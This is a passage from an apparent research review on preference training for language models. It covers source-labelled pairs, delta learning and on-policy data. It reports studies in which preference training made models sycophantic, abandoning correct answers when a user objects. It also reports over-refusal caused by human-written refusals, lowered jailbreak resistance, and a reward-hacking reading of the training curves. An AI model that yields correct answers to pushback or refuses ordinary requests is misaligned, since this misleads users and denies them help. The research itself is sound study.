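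The original dataset raised OLMo 2 1B's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the regenerated datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. These datasets differ in which models wrote the responses, how many models were used and how the responses were labelled, so the researchers ran another experiment, still without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores. For each prompt, they drew two models from different tiers and labelled the higher-tier model's response as chosen. This gave better results than the average single pair of models for three of the four models they trained. For example, Gemma-2-2B's average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points, while Mistral-7B's stayed near zero. Using more sources therefore seems to help, but all the gains remained well below those from the judged data.

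Their data also bear on the failed length control in *More is Less*. The chosen response was longer in more than 80% of pairs from the Qwen and Gemma families but in only 44% to 48% of pairs from the OLMo family, yet the OLMo pairs worked poorly too. Formatting still revealed the source, at least on GSM8K prompts. A classifier using eleven formatting features but not length reached an AUROC of 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00 for another. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random chosen response above a random rejected one, and 0.5 is chance. This makes it more plausible that a model can find another clue after a developer removes one, although the researchers didn't test whether removing the formatting differences would improve training.

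### Whose refusals to use

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese video platform Bilibili, compares two ways to teach a 1.9-billion-parameter model to decline unsafe requests. The rejected response was the model's ordinary answer in both cases. The chosen response was either a refusal from a human-written collection or one that the model itself produced when a system prompt told it to refuse.

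Li and colleagues chose the model's own refusals over human-written ones. The human-written refusals had high perplexity, meaning the model found their wording improbable. Li and colleagues report that training towards them made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities (catastrophic forgetting). They give no measurements for the comparison, so this is a report from practice, not a controlled result. Both options are source-labelled, since the refusal is always the chosen response. They differ in how closely the chosen text resembles the model's normal output.

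Here, outside responses made the model too cautious, whereas in the experiments by Wang and colleagues they left it too willing to comply. The two findings can't be compared directly, because Wang and colleagues tested safety only on harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) warns that a higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean a better safety policy, and points to tests that use harmless prompts that look dangerous. Wang and colleagues ran no such test, so their results don't rule out that the models trained on their own ranked responses were safer partly because they refused more requests of all kinds.

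Some developers avoid outside responses and also control for length. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes pairing the best and worst of four responses from the model being trained, then discarding pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

### Four factors that change together

Source bias is only one of the possible explanations for these results. A comparison between two datasets can involve a change in who wrote the responses, in how the labels were decided, in how far the responses are from what the trained model would write, and in how much better the chosen responses are. The main comparisons change these in different combinations:

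| Comparison | Sources | Labelling rule | Distance from the trained model | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR and Stronger Preferred | Same models, but one edits | Same | Changes | Probably changes |
| GPT-4o's responses chosen, and the model's own ranked responses | Change | Changes | Changes | Probably changes |
| Gemma against Mistral, judged and fixed | Same | Changes | Same | Halves |
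| Judged pool of models and one fixed pair | Change | Changes | Probably changes | Probably changes |
| Human-written and self-generated refusals | Change | Same | Changes | Unknown |

The size of the quality gap is especially hard to hold constant. A stronger source usually differs from the trained model in both quality and style, and a reward model used to measure the gap may score some styles higher regardless of quality. Distance from the trained model is also hard to separate from source, because the trained model assigns lower probability to text from almost any outside model than to its own.

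Researchers could run one missing comparison with fairly little work by taking one GPT-4o response and one response from the trained model for each prompt, then labeling the same pairs once by source and once with a reward model. This would keep the text and its distance from the trained model fixed, as Huang and Goyal did with Gemma and Mistral, but in the setting where the harm to safety was largest. Wang and colleagues describe a variant in which a reward model picks the best and worst from GPT-4o's and the model's own responses, but they don't report it in their results tables.

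## Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one

Most of those experiments count against source-labelled pairs, but some developers still use such pairs and have good evidence for doing so. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's responses to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, without using a judge. Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter model was about as good as the 3-billion-parameter one. Training raised its average score on 11 benchmarks by 6 points, slightly more than training on data judged by GPT-4o did.

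### Learning from two weak models

The delta in the hypothesis is the difference in quality between the chosen and the rejected response. Geng and colleagues propose that in some natural pairs, the chosen response is no better than what the model being trained can already write, so supervised training on it either makes the model worse or has no effect. Preference training on the same pair nevertheless teaches the model to write better responses than the chosen one. They propose only that such pairs exist, so one pair of models that fails to produce them doesn't refute the hypothesis.

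In the first test, which used judged data, the researchers removed every UltraFeedback response by a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained two Llama models on the rest. Supervised training on the chosen responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that had received supervised training but no preference training. Its developers had already built preference data for it, with responses from models as large as Qwen-2.5-72B and about $10,000 worth of scoring by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts, about 265,000 after removing duplicates, and replaced all the responses. They always marked the larger model's response as chosen:

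| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Tülu's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's pairs, judged by GPT-4o | Several models | 63.0 |

About a third of the gain from the best pair came from AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers and can be swayed by style. Excluding AlpacaEval, the best source-labelled pairs and the judged pairs both raised the average by about 4.3 points. The teachers also weren't weak at everything. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the competition problems in MATH, compared with 31.2 for Tülu before training. The clearest support for the hypothesis comes from tests on which the chosen model was no better than Tülu. Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 on GSM8K and Tülu 76.0, but training on the Llama pairs raised Tülu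 to 81.5. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 64.0, but training on the Qwen pairs raised Tülu from 71.3 to 78.6.

Geng and colleagues also had GPT-4o relabel the best dataset. Its labels agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and training on them gave an average of 62.9, against 63.4 for the size rule. This difference is in the opposite direction from Huang and Goyal's result, where always choosing the stronger model did worse than judging the same pairs. GPT-4o's labels still left the data unbalanced. If the larger model wins about 80% of pairs, the asymmetry $A$ falls only from 1 to about 0.6.

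The size rule also has the advantage of not adding a judge's preferences to the labels. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer than the model trained on size labels, probably because GPT-4o tends to choose longer ones. In the size-labelled data, the rejected responses were slightly longer on average (777 tokens against 709). Geng and colleagues suspect that the smallest models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the length limit. This difference between sources is useful, because the trained model should learn to avoid such repetition.

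### How large the quality delta has to be

The researchers varied the quality delta by building 21 datasets, one for each possible pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. Tülu's score after training rose with the average quality delta up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. Tülu 3's judged data followed the same trend, which helps to explain why its chosen responses brought no extra benefit despite scoring higher (4.44 points against 3.98 for Qwen 2.5 3B). The scores also reflect GPT-4o's biases, so part of each measured delta may come from style.

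Supervised training depended much more than DPO on the quality of the chosen responses. It helped only when they came from a model stronger than Tülu, and even the 72B model's responses improved Tülu less than DPO did with the 3B model's responses as chosen. Low chosen quality still limited DPO. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B as the chosen model, Tülu gained less than the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses alone would predict.

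Two of the 21 datasets made Tülu worse. In both, the chosen response came from the 72B model, and the rejected one came from the 32B or the 14B model. DPO lowered the probabilities of both responses in these runs. Geng and colleagues suggest that lowering both is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the trained model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. They leave it an open question what makes a delta useful besides its size.

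### A theorem about two weak teachers

To explain why weak teachers can help, Geng and colleagues analysed a much simpler problem. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and its correct label depends on which side of a boundary it falls. A vector $\theta^*$ defines the true boundary. The student $\theta_0$, the chosen teacher $\theta_c$ and the rejected teacher $\theta_r$ are vectors that define their own boundaries. A model's accuracy depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between its vector and $\theta^*$:

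$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\arccos \alpha}{\pi}$$

Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the three cosines, with $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$. For each input, the better teacher's label is the chosen response and the other teacher's label is the rejected one, whether or not either is correct. The loss is $-\log p(y^+ \mid x) + \log p(y^- \mid x)$, which is simpler than DPO's. When the teachers agree, the two terms cancel and the student learns nothing. When they disagree, it moves towards the better teacher. Averaged over all inputs, it moves in the direction

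$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

Now split each vector into a part along $\theta^*$ and a part perpendicular to it, marked $\perp$. The perpendicular part is a model's error. With the student's vector scaled to length 1, a small step along $v$ improves accuracy if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)\;-\;\alpha_0\,\big\langle \theta_0^{\perp},\,v^{\perp}\big\rangle \;>\;0$$

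The first term is the useful signal. It depends on the gap between the teachers, not on how good either one is, so both can be worse than the student. The second is the spurious term, which measures how much the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's error. When the two align, training reinforces a mistake the student already makes. According to the theorem, training with suitable settings improves the student with high probability when the condition holds and $d$ is large enough.

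The spurious term stays small if the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In the paper's example, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. At least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs then satisfy the condition if the space has more than 2,000 dimensions.

That example shows how modest the guarantee is. The useful part of $v$ has length 0.28, and the perpendicular part has a typical length of 1.25. The student therefore moves about 4.5 times as far along differences between the teachers that are unrelated to correctness as it does in the useful direction. Its accuracy improves to 80.2% at the best stopping point, then declines with further training towards 57%, which is worse than either teacher.

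The result is much better if the two teachers make the same kinds of mistake, because shared errors cancel in $v$. If their error vectors point in exactly the same direction, the student can reach about 87%. This is a good reason to take both models from one family, as Geng and colleagues did. Models from the same family probably share many habits, and by the density-ratio theorem, shared habits get no weight.

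Of the assumptions in this problem, random errors are the least realistic for language models. The models learn from overlapping web text, and often from one another's outputs, so their mistakes are hardly random. In the example with unrelated teachers, a correlation of only 0.16 between the student's error and the difference in the teachers' errors is enough to cancel the useful signal.

### The same method teaches style and unsafe behaviour

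Geng and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a trait that has nothing to do with quality, the number of sections with bold headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 such sections on average before training:

| Training | Bold sections afterwards |
|---|---|
| Supervised, on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
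| DPO, 3 sections chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

The model trained to prefer three sections to two turned nearly every word into a heading. The researchers rightly offer this as evidence for their hypothesis, but it is equally good evidence for source bias. A difference of one heading per pair was enough to change the model's style drastically. Comparing the chosen responses with the model's own wouldn't have revealed this risk, because the chosen responses had fewer headings.

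The safety results were mixed. The researchers measured how often each model refused unsafe requests and how often it resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Higher scores are safer:

| Preference data | Refusal of unsafe requests | Resistance to jailbreaks | Chosen model's resistance minus the rejected model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 90.1 | – |
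| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 96.1 | 89.2 | +4.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 96.5 | 82.0 | +6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 96.3 | 74.7 | −13.5 |
| Tülu 3's judged pairs | 95.6 | 79.1 | Unknown |

Pairing Qwen 2.5 3B with Qwen 2.5 1.5B raised the benchmark average most, but it also reduced jailbreak resistance most. Geng and colleagues point out that the 3B model, which supplied the chosen responses, is itself easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model. They also suspect that the prompts, which all four datasets share, expose few useful differences in safety. Both explanations seem necessary. This was the only pair whose chosen model was the less resistant one, which could explain why it did worst, but resistance also fell with the Llama pair, whose chosen model was more resistant than its rejected one.

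### Olmo 3's preference data

Olmo 3's developers used the method on a large scale, with Qwen3-32B's responses as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected. Their practical reason for using it on the version that reasons at length before answering was that too few open reasoning models existed to supply a varied pool of responses for a judge. In a test on an early 7B version, further supervised training on Qwen3-32B's responses lowered the average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9.

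In this dataset, the developers filtered the chosen responses, but not the rejected ones, for unwanted topics and for statements that named another company's model as the author. This makes the filtered traits look like signs of a bad response, which is presumably welcome here, since Olmo should not identify itself as Qwen.

The dataset for the version that answers directly combines 125,000 source-labelled pairs, 125,000 pairs drawn from a pool of 23 models and judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 pairs that end a longer conversation (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*).

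For the judged half of the data, the developers first updated an older recipe with a better judge and better models, but the results were no better than with the old data. They suspected that the pool had become too good, so the judge was choosing between two strong answers. They then included responses from weak models in every group and used the worst response as the rejected one. The new judged pairs clearly outperformed the old data. This supports delta learning, since making the rejected responses worse improved the trained model. The judged and source-labelled pairs helped on different benchmarks, and training on both gave a better average than training on either alone.

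Length was a known problem in both halves, because the judge tended to prefer longer responses and Qwen3-32B wrote longer ones than Qwen3-0.6B. For ordinary chat and longer conversations, the developers kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. The resulting model wrote much shorter answers and lost some points, especially in mathematics. But the developers almost always preferred it to the wordier version in informal tests, and it also did better after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

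Their other ablations suggest that the model learns something less specific from the pairs than the skills in the prompts. Adding more programming prompts lowered scores on programming tests. As the amount of preference data increased, scores also rose and then fell, peaking at a different amount for each kind of task, so the developers treated dataset size as a setting to tune. The theorem about two teachers would predict a decline after a peak, although other causes are possible.

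### Sycophancy from neutral pairs

Blank and colleagues tested Olmo 3 for sycophantic agreement, a trait its developers had not meant to teach. A model shows this trait when it gives up a correct answer because the user objects. The researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions from MMLU and then challenged its answer, for example with "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The sycophantic agreement rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer, averaged over 11 challenges. All 49 models answered the 1,000 questions correctly at first, so the rate doesn't simply reflect which models know more.

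The 7B Olmo 3 model gave way in 12.5% of cases before preference training, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final reinforcement learning. The rate was 21.1% after training on only the judged half of the data and 38.1% after training on only the source-labelled half. (The 38.1% is from the paper's appendix; the main text has 35%.) When the researchers swapped the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B's responses were the chosen ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. This control kept the prompts and the text of the responses the same, so it rules out the possibility that preference training makes a model sycophantic whatever the labels.

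The swapped model was also worse in general, scoring 39.3% on the full MMLU test, compared with 57.7% for the model with the original labels. Much of the gap came from answers that ran past the length limit before naming an option. When the swapped model did name an option, it was right about half the time. On the 1,000 shared questions, it almost always gave a readable answer, so unreadable answers can't explain why it held firm.

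Blank and colleagues tested whether the teachers' sycophancy predicts the student's by training models on 15 pairings of teachers from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. For each pairing they divided the chosen model's sycophancy rate by the rejected model's and took the natural logarithm. This log-ratio is 0 if the teachers are equally sycophantic and about 3.1 for Olmo 3's pair. It accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy rates.

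They justify the measure by treating the ratio of two sycophancy rates as an approximation to the density ratio. This goes beyond the density-ratio theorem, which concerns responses to prompts in the training data. Those prompts almost never include a user disputing a correct answer. The theorem predicts a preference for text that resembles Qwen3-32B's, but it can't predict what the model will do in a situation the data doesn't cover, so the correlation is an empirical finding about how these models generalise.

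Larger models also tended to be more sycophantic, so the log-ratio could partly stand in for the difference in ability between the teachers. A few pairings help to separate the two explanations:

| Chosen model (its rate) | Rejected model (its rate) | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3-32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
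| OLMo-2-7B (46.4%) | OLMo-2-32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (6.7%) | Qwen3-14B (5.3%) | 6.6% |

In the OLMo 2 family, the smaller model is more sycophantic, and choosing its responses made the student more sycophantic than choosing the larger model's did. This supports the idea that the trait itself transfers. But in the last two rows, choosing Qwen3-14B's responses doubled the student's initial sycophancy rate of 12.5% and choosing Qwen3-4B's halved it, even though Qwen3-14B is slightly less sycophantic. Some other difference between larger and smaller models must also affect the rate.

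One possible explanation is that the model follows instructions more readily after DPO. Six of the 11 challenges tell it to do something, such as correct itself or try again, so a more obedient model will change more answers. In a separate test, the user named a particular wrong answer, and the model gave way in 97.5% of cases before DPO, which left little room for an increase, and in 96.7% afterwards. The increase in changed answers therefore applies only to objections that don't suggest another answer.

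Blank and colleagues looked for sycophantic examples in Olmo 3's data and found none. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn. The user corrects a fact in only 11 pairs, and in none of those does the chosen response give in to a mistaken user. They also had the language model Claude Sonnet 5 rate how strongly each response endorsed the user's view, without telling it which one was chosen. When the user's view was false and only one response endorsed it, that response was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. The pairs therefore appear to teach a model to correct mistaken users, but training on them made it more sycophantic.

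The researchers also failed to trace the effect to particular pairs. They ranked pairs by how closely the difference between the two responses inside the network matched the change DPO caused. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophancy. The sycophancy rate rose gradually with the amount of source-labelled data, from 14.3% after 10,000 random pairs to 33.0% after 100,000, which suggests many pairs each contribute a little.

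Contrast with the weaker model appears to be important. Supervised training on the chosen responses alone raised the rate to only 21.3%, while six other losses that use both chosen and rejected responses raised it to between 32% and 45%. The result also held for another model, whose rate had fallen from 11.4% to 7.0% with Tülu 3's judged data. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but used Qwen3-32B's responses as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected, the rate rose to 27.0%.

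### One pair of models against many

Curci and colleagues approached the method from the theory of source bias. Suppose a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses have some trait, and a share $p_r$ of the rejected model's do. Someone who sees only whether each response has the trait, and guesses when both or neither do, can identify the chosen response with accuracy

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|$$

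In the running example, this accuracy is 90% for lists and 60% for correctness. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change either figure. With many models and a judge who looks only at quality, the average of $p_c - p_r$ over all pairs replaces the single difference. If the trait is unrelated to quality, this average is zero and the accuracy falls to chance. Curci and colleagues acknowledge that the average won't be zero if better models also tend to have the trait, for example by writing longer answers.

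They repeated the experiment described earlier for OLMo 2 1B on six other models, with Qwen3-4B's responses chosen over Qwen3-0.6B's. The table shows the change in average score on seven benchmarks:

| Trained model | Many models, judged | Qwen3-4B over 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +3.83 | +1.64 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | −1.02 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | +1.14 | −2.99 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | −0.71 |
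| Aya-23-8B | +1.77 | +0.76 |

The judged data did better every time. The researchers also tried four more pairs of teachers on four of these models, and the judged data did better in 18 of the 20 comparisons. Instruction-following accounts for much of the gap. On IFEval, Qwen1.5-4B gained 13.67 points from the judged data and nothing on average from the single pairs. A judge can detect that a large model ignored part of an instruction, but the size rule marks its response as chosen anyway.

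The models also learned to tell chosen from rejected responses much more easily in the single-pair data, with a difference in accuracy of about 27% during training. Curci and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking, because the benchmark scores didn't improve to match. Source bias would have this effect, but so would a more consistent difference in quality. They considered it impractical to remove the stylistic differences from such a varied dataset. Their results establish that single pairs did worse than judged data from many models and that style often reveals the source, but not that single pairs did worse because style revealed the source.

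### How a defender could reply

The choice of teachers may explain part of delta learning's weak results here. OLMo 2 1B gained 0.46 and 0.67 points from the two pairs that used Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected responses, and lost between 0.44 and 0.88 points with the other three. In two of those three, the rejected model was OLMo 2 1B Instruct, a further-trained version of the same model, which solves 67% of GSM8K problems compared with 52% for the model being trained. In the third it was Gemma-2-9B, which is stronger still. Geng and colleagues suspected that their two failures came from training a model away from responses better than its own. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2-1.5B gained more from the OLMo pairs than from the Qwen3 pairs, and even its best pair brought less than half the gain from the judged data.

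Another possible objection is that Curci and colleagues trained for a fixed 1,000 steps, whereas Olmo 3's developers found that they had to stop at the right point. Curci and colleagues did try lower learning rates for the single pairs, because higher ones often did serious damage. A method that works only with careful tuning may still be worth using because its data are so easy to produce, but its users need a reliable way to notice when training has gone too far.

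A defender of delta learning could also argue that Stronger Preferred, where GPT-4-turbo's answers made Llama worse, is a different case. Its rejected responses came from Llama itself, and its two sources were models from different companies. Delta learning usually takes both responses from one model family, so more of the sources' habits should cancel out. This argument is sound but limited, because the sycophancy results also came from a single family.

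The best reply to the concern about sycophancy is that the choice of teachers causes the problem, not the labelling rule. Judged pairs from Olmo 3's pool also raised the sycophancy rate, while choosing OLMo-2-32B over OLMo-2-7B left it almost unchanged. Blank and colleagues themselves suggest using chosen and rejected models that are about equally sycophantic, and consider a judge with a large pool the realistic way to do this. Matching the teachers in advance works only for traits that someone has thought to measure. None of the 11 benchmarks used by Geng and colleagues tests whether a model keeps a correct answer when a user objects, so higher scores on them would not reveal a rise in sycophancy.

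## Source differences and on-policy data

Delta learning takes both responses from outside models, so both may be unlike anything the trained model would write. This weakness would be unrelated to the labels, and advocates of on-policy data would use it to explain many of the results above. Distance from the trained model is a separate problem from source bias. A developer can fix a difference in sources by taking both responses from one outside model, but has to sample from the trained model itself to fix the distance.

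Separating the two explanations requires comparisons across four kinds of preference data: on-policy or off-policy, with responses from the same source or different sources. On-policy responses from different sources are the rarest. *P2-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides an example in which a model answers each question about an image twice, once with an enlarged crop of the relevant region added and once with that region partly erased. The answer given with the crop is always the chosen response.

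| | Both responses share a source | The sources differ |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | The model's own samples, ranked by a judge; many published comparisons | One model given two different inputs; P2-DPO, without a comparison that isolates the pairs |
| Off-policy | One other model's samples, ranked by a judge; a few comparisons | UltraFeedback and fixed pairs of models; many comparisons |

P2-DPO outperformed methods that rely on human feedback, but it also changed the loss, so it is unclear how much the pairs contributed. Pairs with one on-policy response, such as a GPT-4o response chosen over the model's own, fall between the two rows on the right.

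The left column isolates distance best, because its chosen and rejected responses come from the same source. There, Huang and Goyal found that Llama-2 learned much more from its own ranked responses than from Gemma's, but Llama-3.2 learned slightly more from Gemma's.

### What DPO does to improbable responses

DPO's loss depends on how far training has moved the two responses apart, not on how likely either one is. For one pair, leaving out the prompt, the gradient is

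$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y^-)-\hat r(y^+)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-)\Big]$$

where $\hat r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ is DPO's score. The logistic factor is the weight on the pair. It starts at one half and shrinks as the chosen response's score pulls ahead.

Suppose both responses have 200 tokens and the reference model gives each token a probability of about 5%. Each response then has a log-probability of about −600, while one that the model would typically write might have −100. Training raises the chosen response to −580 and lowers the rejected one to −620. At $\beta=0.1$ the scores now differ by 4, so the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.018 and the weight on the pair from 0.5 to 0.018. The pair now has little further effect on training, but the model still has practically no chance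 of writing the chosen response. For that response to become as likely as a typical one, its log-probability would have to rise by 500 from its original −600, which corresponds to a score of 50.

The scores would also differ by 4 if the chosen response's log-probability fell by 10 and the rejected response's fell by 50. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) also notes this possibility.

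Training does change what the model writes, because different responses share words and depend on the same parameters. But it may transfer habits more easily than content. Raising the probability of an opening list marker from 5% to 95% adds 2.9 to a response's log-probability, a small part of the 20 that the chosen response gained in the example. A model could therefore learn a distant source's short habits long before it could write that source's answers. If so, source bias gets worse as the source gets further from the trained model, and the two explanations partly overlap.

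### Whether the gradient vanishes

Zhang and colleagues give another reason to avoid off-policy data. They argue that if the reference model gives the chosen response almost no probability, the denominator in the response's score approaches zero. The score then goes to infinity, the pair's weight goes to zero, and the model learns nothing from the pair.

The formula doesn't support this, because the trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so the numerator equals the denominator. Their ratio starts at 1, the score at 0 and the weight at one half, however improbable the response is. The score could become huge only if the trained model had already learned to write a response that the reference model wouldn't.

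The other factor in the gradient tends to be larger for improbable text. A network produces a number called a logit for each possible token, and the slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 minus its probability. This is 0.95 for a token with a probability of 5%, and 0.05 for a token with a probability of 95%. The difficulty comes later, when the scores are far enough apart that the gradient becomes tiny. This can happen long before the response becomes likely.

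Zhang and colleagues also say that a model can't learn a response if the reference model gives it a probability of exactly zero. That is correct, but language models give almost any text a nonzero probability.

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) differentiate DPO's loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. They find that the slope for the rejected response is $\pi_\theta(y^+)/\pi_\theta(y^-)$ times as steep as the slope for the chosen one. As the rejected response becomes rare, its slope grows without bound, and they conclude that DPO ends up merely suppressing rejected responses. This imbalance depends on the choice of variable, because the loss contains log-probabilities, and with respect to those the two slopes are always equal and opposite.

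Their account of where the lost probability goes is more convincing. Chosen and rejected responses share many tokens, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the probability of the other. That probability then moves to responses that are not in the data. Pan and colleagues state a theorem that a training step leaves the probability of these unseen responses unchanged, but this can't be exactly true because all the probabilities must add up to one.

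Yan and colleagues illustrated the effect with a small network that had ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the data. Responses representing on-policy data started with a probability of 0.12, and those representing off-policy data started with 0.02. When both the chosen and rejected responses started at 0.12, the probability of the best response rose to about 0.6, and little probability moved to the unseen responses.

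### The case for on-policy data

Two papers from 2024 are the usual references for the on-policy view. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, by Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, used experiments and theory and found that methods with on-policy sampling generally did better. *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, by Tang, Guo and colleagues, studied the gap empirically. Yan and colleagues cite it for the general finding that DPO works best when both responses come from the model being trained.

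Yan and colleagues then tested this on mathematics with two Baichuan2 models. For the on-policy pairs, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. The off-policy chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions, and the off-policy rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. The last two columns show how often GPT-4 gave the trained model's answer full marks:

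| Chosen response | Rejected response | What decides the label | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Model's own | Model's own | GPT-4 | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Dataset's solution | Model's own | Source | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Model's own | Qwen1.5-7B's | Source | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Dataset's solution | Qwen1.5-7B's | Source | 26.8% | 46.6% |

On-policy pairs did best for both models, but they were also the only pairs with a single source and the only ones in which GPT-4 had compared the two responses. The table therefore supports the source explanation no less than the distance explanation. The 33B results fit poorly with a simple distance explanation, because pairs with two off-policy responses did better than either kind of pair with one off-policy response.

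### When outside responses work better

In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues came closer to separating the explanations. They trained Zephyr-7B, a model with supervised training but no preference training, on three sets of pairs with the same prompts. PairRM labelled all of them, so source never decided the label. The table shows the change in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, first for the original model, which started at 8.1%, and then for a model that had already trained on UltraFeedback:

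| Pairs | Cell | First round | After a round on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr's own samples | On-policy, one source | +5.58 | +12.51 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct's samples | Off-policy, one source | +5.41 | +8.55 |
| UltraFeedback's responses | Off-policy, different sources | +12.65 | +3.00 |

In the first round, the two single-source sets performed almost the same despite their difference in distance, and the mixed-source pairs did far better than either. In the second round, both single-source sets did better than the mixed-source pairs.

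Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A model benefits from diverse data during the first stage, which they call preference injection, and from high-quality data during the second, preference fine-tuning. They included the Llama pairs to separate diversity and quality from policy distance. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge, a random response from the Llama pairs beat UltraFeedback's chosen response 58.8% of the time after controlling for length, so the Llama pairs had higher quality. To measure diversity, they tracked the difference between the log-probabilities of the two responses in each pair. It stayed near zero for the Llama pairs and fluctuated much more for UltraFeedback.

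The separation is only partial. Responses from two different models will usually differ more in log-probability, so this measure of diversity also reflects the difference in sources. Llama's higher quality could have offset any harm from distance in the first round. The second round on UltraFeedback also reused data the model had already seen. When the first round used Zephyr's own samples instead, a following round on UltraFeedback added 8.52 points, compared with 5.46 from another round on its own samples. Repetition therefore probably explains part of the drop to 3.00.

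Sun and colleagues also argue that distance can't be the main factor, because a smaller model, Phi-2, lost 1.60 points when trained on its own samples and gained 0.16 when trained on UltraFeedback. This shows that on-policy data isn't always better, but distance could still do some harm that better outside responses can outweigh.

To determine a model's stage, the paper uses PairRM to compare the model's own responses with the dataset's. If the dataset's win more often, the developer should train on the dataset. (The paper defines its score as the dataset's share of wins, but its algorithm and results make sense only if the score is the model's share.) Across five models and three starting points for each, this rule picked the better data in 14 of 15 cases, though some of the differences were tiny. Despite the theory of stages, the rule measures only whose responses PairRM prefers, not diversity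 or distance.

Other results fit the same rule. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, compared four training methods, including DPO and their own method, QRPO, with 225 runs for each. They trained on either dataset responses or samples from the starting model, which they call "off-policy" because the samples aren't refreshed during training. Most methods did best with the dataset responses from Magpie-Air, which come from a Llama model stronger than the ones they trained. With UltraFeedback, whose responses they judged to be worse than the starting models' own, most methods did best with the models' own samples. Supervised training on the chosen responses showed a similar pattern, raising the AlpacaEval score of Tülu-3-8B-SFT from 18.1% to 23.0% with Magpie-Air and lowering it to 9.8% with UltraFeedback.

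The Magpie-Air responses all come from one model, so a difference between sources can't explain the result. The result also depended on how far training could move the model. With QRPO at $\beta=0.1$, the starting model's samples worked better once the researchers had scored enough of them. At $\beta=0.003$, which allows much larger changes, the outside responses gave the best results. Training on responses far from the model's own therefore seems to hurt, but how much depends on the training settings and the quality of the outside responses.

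### How much chosen quality explains

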